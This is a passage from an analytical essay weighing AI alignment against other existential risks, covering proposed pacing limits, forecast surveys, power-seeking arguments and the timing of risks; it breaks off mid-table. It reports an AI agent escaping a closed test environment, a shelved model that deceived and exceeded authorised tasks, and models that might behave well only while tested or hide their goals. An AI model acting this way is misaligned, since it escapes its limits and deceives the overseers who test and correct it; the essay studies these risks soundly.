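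The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), commenting on their post in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes the text so far, although companies could still agree on specific limits and inspectors later.

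A law could supply the missing enforcement. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). But it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately. By then, the leading companies expect to have handed their AI research over to AI agents, or to be close to doing so.

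### How to measure the limit

Setting a limit on AI requires a measure, and OpenAI proposes perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

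Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss alone would have serious gaps. His main worry is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could happen without human oversight.

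Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

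Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which a company trains a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and no limit would apply to it. Inspectors would notice that, but a company might also change how it splits text into pieces, and it could be unclear whether that counted as cheating.

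The objection most relevant to alignment is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of artificial environments for this training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore gain time but make alignment harder. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

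Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a related plan to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also intends to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so they can verify its safety practices.

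Larsen and colleagues share many of these worries and still support OpenAI's proposal. They think better reinforcement learning might be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build something smarter despite the limit. But they argue that this shows the limit is incomplete, and that companies could add other limits once they had agreed on one. Their argument depends on the first agreement leading to more, and they acknowledge that the agreement might instead crowd out better proposals.

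### Whether a halt is more attainable than alignment

Stopping AI development worldwide may be even harder than solving alignment. Companies and governments would have to give up, for years, something they expect to make them rich and powerful. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a 2024 post by an alignment researcher who finds MIRI's arguments compelling, puts the chance of humanity giving up strong AI at "almost zero". One reader of MIRI's announcement predicted that the institute would fail to influence politics but would discourage people from doing technical research.

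MIRI accepts that a halt is unlikely, so its case depends on comparing small chances. In the invented example, a 25-year halt raises the chance of solving alignment from zero to 50%, so a campaign that made such a halt 0.1 percentage points more likely would add 0.05 points to the chance of solving alignment. Without a halt, the research project would add nothing. For someone who expects the research to take 2 to 10 years, however, the project would add 6 points even without a halt, and the campaign looks like a poor use of money unless it can raise the chance of a halt by far more than 0.1 points.

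The 2024 post argues that the choice depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, people should try to stop AI development, and if it is less hard, they should mostly work on alignment. The post warns that the two camps' public messages could cancel each other out, with one telling governments that alignment is hopeless and the other that it is feasible. It tentatively suggests that people compromise by working hard on alignment while also slowing AI down as far as they can.

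A commenter replied that the difficulty of alignment doesn't settle whether governments should intervene. Someone who expects disaster might still oppose government involvement because they think it would make disaster more likely, while someone who thinks the risk is moderate might favour government action to end the race between companies. The quality of the likely intervention also matters, and the gaps in the proposed perplexity limit show that even a well-meant intervention can have bad side effects.

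The off-switch is easier to get than a halt because governments could build it without agreeing to ever use it. It would be most useful if a serious but survivable AI disaster changed people's minds. MIRI expects that policy work done now might help in such a case. If the first serious disaster kills everyone, as Yudkowsky fears, the switch would help only if governments used it beforehand in response to a warning.

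### Who would gain from a pause

If only the careful companies stop, the less careful ones take the lead. OpenAI gives this as its reason for wanting shared rules. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses alone may delay its own systems without delaying superintelligence much.

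The usual reply is that a pause has to cover everyone. MIRI wants the major governments to agree to one that lasts until they can also keep these systems away from malicious or careless people. That answers the objection in principle, but it makes a halt harder to achieve, because it has to include the countries and companies that least want to join. An agreement among the leading companies is easier, and might gain as much time as the next company would need to catch up.

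Even a universal limit could later help careless developers. Larsen and colleagues point out that if companies can't train stronger models but can keep looking for better methods, they will build up a backlog of unused progress, called an "overhang". A spy or a leak could pass it to someone outside the agreement. If the agreement ended, a company could use the whole backlog at once and make several years' progress in a few months, just when slow and steady progress would be safest.

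Suppose superintelligence would arrive in four years without a limit. If companies obey a two-year limit and then use their backlog to catch up, superintelligence arrives after four and a half years. The limit has gained only six months, and the last stretch of development is much faster than without the limit.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang is harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time does good. Governments might also lift the limit gradually, or never. Other ways of slowing AI also risk an overhang. A company that moves its computers from AI research to other uses can move them back, and one that delays releasing its models has stronger models waiting. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like companies to limit the search for better pretraining methods as well as the pretraining of frontier models. Inspectors would find a limit on that search much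 harder to check than a single number, since a good idea may be known to only one researcher and never written down.

### The cost of delay in lives and income

A delay also prolongs exposure to nuclear war, pandemics and other state risks. And if aligned AI would cure diseases and make people much richer, the delay harms everyone who dies or stays poor while waiting for it.

Growiec and Prettner use an economic model to weigh such gains against the risk of extinction. In the model, a benevolent planner decides for all of humanity whether to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The planner can also pay to reduce the risk. AI takes over the economy in both the good and bad outcomes, but in the good one its goals match human flourishing, while in the bad ones they don't and humanity dies out immediately or later.

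Growiec and Prettner assume in their model that AI brings very large benefits. Once machines can do all the work, output grows as fast as the stock of computers and robots, which they expect to expand by 20–30% a year. They assume that shortages of energy or hardware won't hold this back. They also expect AI to take over the main decisions in the economy, because firms that keep slower human decision-makers will lose to firms that don't.

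They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk can't be brought down to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This holds for what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion. It may not hold if there is no upper limit on how good a year of life can be, because a small chance of unlimited wellbeing can then outweigh a large chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a large amount for safety.

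The upper limit on the value of a year of life affects how much extinction risk a planner should accept. Suppose a year is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is income as a multiple of today's. A year at today's income is then worth 6, and no income can make it worth more than 7. A planner choosing between today's income for ever and unlimited income with a chance p of immediate extinction should choose unlimited income only if 7 × (1 − p) is more than 6, so p must be below one in seven. If a year could be worth up to 60, the planner should accept any risk below 90%.

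The same formula can give a rough estimate of the losses from delay. Suppose income grows by 25% a year with transformative AI and 3% without it, and everyone shares in the growth equally. The table compares developing the AI now with waiting ten years.

| | Income if AI comes now | Income after a ten-year delay | Value of a year of life if AI comes now | Value after a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
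| In 10 years | 9.3 times today's | 1.3 times | 6.89 | 6.26 |
| In 20 years | 87 times today's | 12.5 times | 6.99 | 6.92 |

The loss of income is enormous, but the loss of wellbeing is about 9% when the gap is widest and 1% ten years later, whereas extinction would eliminate all wellbeing. People who are very poor now would lose more than the average person by waiting, because they would gain far more from extra income than the formula implies for the typical person.

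The lives lost to delay are easier to compare with the risk. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose generously that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, and that a misaligned one would kill everybody. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The threshold is lower for people who think catastrophe is likely, since many of those who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

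In the first example, each extra year beyond the tenth raises the chance of solving alignment by 2.5 percentage points, so waiting easily passes this test. Someone who puts the whole risk from misaligned AI at 1% would reject delay, because a single year would have to remove most of that risk to pass. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, since they too would lose their lives to extinction but would lose very little from a year's wait.

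The planner in the economic model can decide for everyone whether to build the AI, which nobody in the real world can do. A government that stopped its own companies from building it would give up part of the income and might not reduce the risk much if other countries carried on. Growiec and Prettner's main recommendation also differs from MIRI's. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and alignment research, which MIRI expects won't be finished in time.

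## Whether alignment really is the least likely requirement

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, but most people who publish estimates think AI will probably not cause an existential catastrophe. The product argument adds little to the case for alignment at the probabilities they give. Some of them also think nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

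### Estimates for different risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put unaligned AI at one in ten, engineered pandemics at one in 30, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at one in 1,000 each. He also gave one in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and one in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopia.

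If these risks are independent, humanity has a 0.90 chance of getting through AI and about a 0.91 chance of getting through everything else. In the product argument, cutting AI risk by a percentage point is worth s₂/s₁ times as much as cutting the other risks by a point. Here that ratio is 0.91/0.90, so a point on AI is worth about 1% more than a point on all the other risks together, and about 7% more than a point on engineered pandemics alone. Someone who accepts these figures might still put AI first because a large risk leaves more to remove, but that is an argument about addressability.

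Ord said that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. With AI at 30%, the ratio rises to 1.3. With AI at 3%, it falls to 0.94, which makes AI a smaller danger than the rest combined. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls a factor of three surprisingly precise for this subject and criticizes Ord for not saying exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. If the 10% includes obedient AI that helps a dictator take over, the chance that alignment itself fails is below 10%.

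In 2024, Ord said that none of his main estimates had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions path now looked unlikely, and that nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. For pandemics and AI, he saw changes in both directions. One hopeful change in AI was that language models were not inherently agents, but this is a weaker reason for hope now that companies routinely run them as agents.

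Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgement. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about similar risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they included experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's figures.

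| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Pandemics | 3.3% | 0.012% | 1.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | 17% | 1% | 9% |

AI ranks first in the columns for existential catastrophe and extinction, but nuclear war ranks first in the column for mass death. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disaster would have to kill all but about one in 1.6 million people. A nuclear war could kill a billion people and still fall far short of that, whereas a hostile AI might keep looking for survivors. Some tournament teams doubted that it would, because an AI would gain little from hunting down people in remote places. Neither of the superforecasters'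 columns includes a permanent AI takeover that leaves most people alive, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe.

The tournament's AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters, with median forecasts of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 12% for an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The two groups' track records don't show which is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower risks, but that group included only five AI experts, and being good at guessing colleagues' opinions may have little to do with forecasting extinction.

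When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters put extinction from AI below 1%. But when the superforecasters imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that otherwise spent nothing on these risks, their final answers put nuclear war first. They may have thought that AI deserved less money than nuclear war overall but was more underfunded in 2022. Underfunding is a good reason to fund AI work even if alignment is likely.

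### Surveys about AI

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. 1,321 respondents estimated the probability, with no time limit, that AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

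Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those already worried about AI might have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good reason to doubt that this produced the result, because the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to cause a disaster by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate as 2% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

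With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a disaster on this scale from any cause. If 10 percentage points of that come from AI, the chance of avoiding all the other causes is about 94%, and the ratio s₂/s₁ is 1.05. Even in this more alarming scenario, a one-point increase in the chance of avoiding an AI disaster is worth only about 5% more than a one-point increase in the chance of avoiding the others.

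The experts didn't think the rapid case was the most likely. In the spring, their median date for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. They also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete three- to four-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

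Faster progress would raise the older estimates too. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%.

Some recent figures are much higher because of who answered. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a mean of 50.5% for AI alone among people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard. People who choose to work on these risks or attend an event about them are likely to be worried already.

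Other figures are hard to compare, such as those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counts a $100 billion loss as catastrophic. The 241 language models that Kauk queried gave a median of 10%, but he thinks their answers mostly repeat what people have written, so their agreement shouldn't be counted as 241 more opinions.

### Who the product argument is for

The table shows the most that a point on AI could be worth on each estimate, which is 1/s₁ times a point elsewhere.

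| Who | Event | Period | Chance | Most a point on AI can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% | 1.004 times |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% | 1.03 times |
| AI researchers, 2023, median | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | 5% | 1.05 times |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | By 2100 | 10% | 1.11 times |
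| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% | 1.11 times |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | 16.2% | 1.19 times |
| Harvard audience, mean | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | 50.5% | 2.02 times |

A few people are far more pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe above 95%, though it puts that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, under 0.01%. If the chance of surviving AI is 5% and the chance of surviving everything else is Ord's 91%, raising the first by one percentage point is worth about 18 times as much as raising the second by one. For it to be worth at least twice as much, the chance of surviving AI would have to be below about 46%. The product argument is therefore strong only for people who think an AI catastrophe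 is more likely than not.

A funder who can't decide between the camps should average their probabilities first, then calculate the relative value of reducing AI risk. Suppose the funder thinks the chance of surviving AI is equally likely to be 5% or 99%. The average is 52%, which makes a percentage point gained on AI worth 1.75 times as much as one gained elsewhere. Calculating the ratio separately for each camp and averaging the results would give nearly 10. That is far too high, because work on other risks is still valuable if the optimists are right.

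The camps start from different views of AI. Growiec and Prettner describe one group of experts who see it as a controllable tool and another who see it as an uncontrollable agent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little of the main ideas in AI safety. Learning those ideas may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be the ones who learn them.

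### The optimiser's curse

Someone who makes rough estimates of many threats and picks the worst will tend to pick one they have overestimated, which is known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of getting through AI and an 80% chance of avoiding nuclear war, and a forecaster's estimate of each is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. The lower of the two estimates will be 70% three times out of four, so on average the forecaster will give the "least likely requirement" a 75% chance when its true chance is 80%.

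The error can be enormous when the risks are small and the estimates vague. In one 2026 simulation of 100 imaginary threats, the worst-looking threat typically seemed about 60,000 times as probable as it was. The simulation rests on these assumptions:

- True probabilities start at one in ten million, and threats become ten times rarer for each tenfold increase in probability.
- About two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth.
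- Each estimate's error is independent of the others.

With ten threats instead of 100, the typical overestimate was about a thousandfold. Another version had 50 well-understood threats and 50 speculative ones, with much larger errors in the estimates for the speculative threats. The worst-looking speculative threat typically seemed 175 times as dangerous as the worst-looking well-understood one, but was really only a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, and AI is surely the more speculative of the two.

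The first assumption nearly determines the answer. Under it, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 10% is only about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who accepts it should distrust an estimate of 10% for AI, whatever the argument for that estimate. The assumed pattern describes earthquakes and floods fairly well, since small events far outnumber large ones, but nobody knows whether it holds across different kinds of existential threat. The errors may not be independent either. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Someone who overestimates every risk may still rank the threats correctly.

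The curse is a good reason to lower an estimate for AI somewhat, and this matters most to pessimists. If someone raises their estimate of humanity's chance of surviving AI from 5% to 50%, the value of adding a percentage point to that chance falls from 18 times the value of adding one elsewhere to less than twice.

### Whether AI would seek power

Most high estimates rely on the idea that a misaligned AI would try to take power, since power helps with almost any goal. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who later joined Anthropic, broke this argument into steps and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. By 2070:

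- People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a reasonable cost (65%).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems in use seek power in ways that do very large damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth (65%).

The product of these probabilities is about 14%. Carlsmith put the overall chance that the damage would grow into an existential catastrophe at 5%. AI agents now do most of the work of building new AI, so the first two steps look close to certain. If the probabilities of both steps are set to 100% and the others stay the same, the 5% rises to about 10%.

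In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the later steps. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve many goals, but denies that it would seek power regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that an AI would threaten humanity only if it wanted power so much, and cared so little about anything else, that it would accept disempowering everyone.

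Thorstad thinks ordinary misalignment falls far short of this. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He also doubts that training will produce much worse errors in advanced systems. In a well-known experiment, an agent that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys instead, but it was a very simple system. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

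Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping one's options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish a catastrophic desire for power either. Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, so a fact about most possible goals may not apply to the goals that training produces.

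Thorstad's case against the leading arguments is strong, but it doesn't establish how likely power-seeking is. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently when given a long task and a reward to earn. Thorstad also notes that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. Someone whose high estimate of that likelihood rests mainly on the idea that nearly all goals lead to takeover should lower it, but there is less reason to do so if the estimate relies more on how current models behave.

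### How recent models behave

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

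The test results count against Thorstad's hope that more capable models will misbehave less because they understand morality better. Developers trained this model to be useful and honest, but it still deceived people more than OpenAI would accept. The AI agent that escaped from a closed test environment at the same company also counts against that hope. But neither incident shows that a model had a lasting goal of its own, let alone that it wanted to rule the world.

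OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is mildly reassuring, because the tests caught the problem before release and the company accepted a delay. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Both are some evidence against the assumption that companies will deploy whatever they build. They are less reassuring about superintelligence, because a more capable model might recognise the tests and behave well until they were over.

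Suppose these events are, on balance, twice as likely in a world where alignment will fail as in one where it will succeed. Someone who put the risk from AI at 10% should then raise that estimate to about 18%, and someone who put it at 95% should raise it to about 97.4%. For the first person, the value of a point on AI, compared with a point elsewhere, rises only from 1.01 to 1.12. For the second, it doubles from 18 to 36. If the events are equally likely in both worlds, because a good safety process would also uncover failures like this, neither person should change their estimate.

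No large survey of researchers or forecasters has been done since these events. The researchers answered in 2023, before companies relied on AI agents, and the 2026 panel answered in June. Faster progress would also explain some of the change in any new survey, because it makes dangerous systems likely to arrive sooner whether or not today's models behave well.

### How good a surviving future would be

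Alignment could be the least likely way for humanity to fail to survive and still not be the weakest factor in how well the future goes. Forethought, a research organisation, makes this argument in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). It splits the expected value of the future into P, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K, how good the future would be if humanity avoids it. An action's benefit is then

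(change in P) × K + (new P) × (change in K).

This is the product argument again, with K as one of the factors. On Ord's figures, P is about 0.83. If a future without a catastrophe would on average achieve only 20% of the best possible value, raising K by one percentage point would do about four times as much good as raising P by one. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving AI would put P below 0.05, and raising P would then do more good than raising K.

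Reducing existential risk can make things worse. In one of Forethought's examples, a world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. The expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95.

Bostrom defends putting existential risk first by arguing that likely futures may be either very good or very bad. Any good enough civilisation might keep improving until it was close to ideal. If so, K is already near its maximum and only P needs work. Forethought replies that a dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out.

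Another defence is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. Hardly anyone would swap a world of a hundred billion people living free and happy lives on a healthy Earth for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If such a world is close to the limit, most futures in which humanity survives might be too. Forethought finds this defence inadequate as well, partly because it depends on one view of what is valuable, and other plausible views lead to different conclusions.

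K matters for the very long run only if people can change it in a way that lasts. Forethought thinks they can, because advanced AI might soon let somebody permanently determine the world's institutions, the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space. The 2026 panel gives some reason for concern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

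But K is even harder to estimate than the chance of surviving AI. People who disagree about what makes a future good could put K at 5% or 95% without disagreeing about any fact. It is also unclear how much anyone can raise K now. Some of Forethought's suggestions would also help with P. For example, an international agreement to delay advanced AI would give people more time to think about what they value and alignment researchers more time to work. A funder could support such an agreement without deciding which factor is lower.

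## Whether the risks that come sooner should be dealt with sooner

Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk gives no reason to deal with the earlier one first. Suppose a pandemic could end civilisation in 2030 and misaligned AI could end it in 2040, and humanity has a 90% chance of getting through the pandemic and a 60% chance of getting through AI. The chance of getting through both is 54%. Swapping the dates changes neither that figure nor how much an extra percentage point on either chance would add to it.

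The dates matter to people alive in the 2030s, who would lose ten more years of life in the earlier catastrophe than in the later one. But those ten years hardly matter compared with a future that might last thousands of centuries.

The case for securing preconditions first therefore needs a further premise. Work on the earlier risk might have an earlier deadline, produce skills and money that help with the later risk, or teach people something that improves their later work.

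### Deadlines, resources and learning

Suppose a team needs five years to prepare for a pandemic and another five to align AI, and that the pandemic risk arrives in five years and the AI risk in ten. If the team starts with the pandemic, it finishes both jobs in time, because the AI work can wait five years. If it starts with AI, the work on the pandemic comes too late.

That float disappears if the AI work takes ten years from start to finish. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this "serial depth" and was less sure about it than about the other effects he discussed. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, far less than the 25 years in Soares's illustration. But even a two-year delay is long if superintelligence is five years away.

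Ord was more confident about work that builds up resources. A student who gets a degree early has more years to use it. Money invested in the stock market might pay for twice as much work two or three decades later, and an hour spent recruiting people to a cause might lead to a hundred hours of work by others. Money, political influence and committed people are also flexible, so they keep their value if another risk turns out to be the important one.

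Work on only some of the preconditions would help alignment in this way. A diplomat who negotiates a treaty on nuclear weapons gains experience and contacts that could help with a treaty on AI. An engineer who designs better air filters for a pandemic learns little that an alignment researcher can use.

Waiting is often better because people learn more about which work is needed. Ord describes someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then finds that another risk was more important or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He calls this "nearsightedness", because people see distant dangers less clearly than close ones. He thought it plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much if done decades ahead rather than later, but that recruiting people or finding a better strategy could be worth ten times as much if done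 early.

When Ord wrote this, AI looked like one of the distant dangers. Experts in a survey gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. He therefore wanted more effort to go into strategy, skills and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. That decade is over, and AI now looks much closer. By Ord's reasoning, there is far less to gain from delaying alignment research.

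Some readers disagreed with Ord at the time. One pointed out that a movement needs interesting research to attract researchers, and that people learn things by doing research that they can't learn by planning. The movement might also collapse before it used what it had saved. In January 2026, another reader sided with Ord, arguing that the community should have put more into growth and less into research because it still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems.

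### Risks that accumulate and risks that come once

State risks, such as nuclear war, are worth reducing quickly, because disarming in 2030 instead of 2040 would remove ten years of danger. People also have reason to prepare for transition risks, such as the arrival of superintelligence, but a safety method finished a month before the transition is as useful as one finished ten years before it.

How urgent the state risks are depends on how long people will face them before superintelligence arrives. Suppose all the risks other than AI come to 0.1% a year, which is roughly what Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply if they are spread evenly over the century. The total is

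1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5% over five years, and

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3% over thirty years.

Now suppose that developers have an 80% chance of aligning superintelligence. If it is five years away, eliminating every other risk until then would raise humanity's overall chance from 79.6% to 80%. Raising the chance of alignment from 80% to 80.4% would do as much good. If superintelligence is thirty years away, eliminating the other risks would raise the overall chance by 2.4 percentage points, about six times as much.

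Short timelines therefore weaken the case for dealing with the other risks first, because they leave less time for those risks to happen and for new laws or vaccines to take effect. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. Even at 0.3% a year, the other risks would add up to only 1.5% over five years.

These risks might continue after superintelligence arrives, if it can't or doesn't remove them. Reducing them would then be worth more than the calculation suggests. But most of the danger would come after superintelligence, and people would still have time to deal with much of it then.

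### What a year's delay gains and costs

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compared the risk that a year's delay would remove with the risk it would add. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. At that rate, researchers would need about fifty years to solve alignment.

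McAleese took estimates of the other risks from Ord. The state risks, mainly nuclear war and environmental damage, come to about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without building up much state risk.

Ord's estimates of the existential risk from engineered pandemics, unforeseen inventions and other man-made sources besides AI add up to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese thought that if this total was higher than the risk from AI, or rising, hurrying superintelligence might make humanity safer, because an aligned superintelligence could help reduce the other risks.

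However, whether to delay another year depends on how much risk that year would add and remove, not on the totals. Spread evenly, a risk of 8% a century adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year, whereas a year of alignment research removes one point. On these numbers, a fifty-year delay would raise the chance of surviving all the risks from 50% to about 95%. Delay would stop helping only when a year of research removed less risk than a year of waiting added. McAleese expected this to happen eventually, as researchers ran out of easy problems.

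The guess of one point a year is the weak part of the calculation. If alignment research progressed at a twentieth of that speed, delay would gain almost nothing. The danger from new technologies probably wouldn't be spread evenly over time either. It might be close to zero until somebody learned to make a terrible weapon cheaply, and then jump.

McAleese also suggested that reducing the other risks would let humanity delay superintelligence more safely. That is a reason to work on preconditions early, but mainly for people who think a long delay is achievable. If companies will build superintelligence in five years whatever happens, there will be no long delay to make safer.

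McAleese's analysis relies on forecasts that are now old. Most of its sources gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040, though the date in one survey was 2066. If superintelligence instead arrives in 2030, then under McAleese's assumptions the risk from AI would fall by only eight percentage points after 2022, to 42%.

### When superintelligence might arrive

Current forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives his own median and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026) compares the Forecasting Research Institute's panel with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last column of the table applies the rate of 0.1% a year from the end of 2026.

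| Who | What they are predicting | Central date | Other risks until then |
|---|---|---|---|
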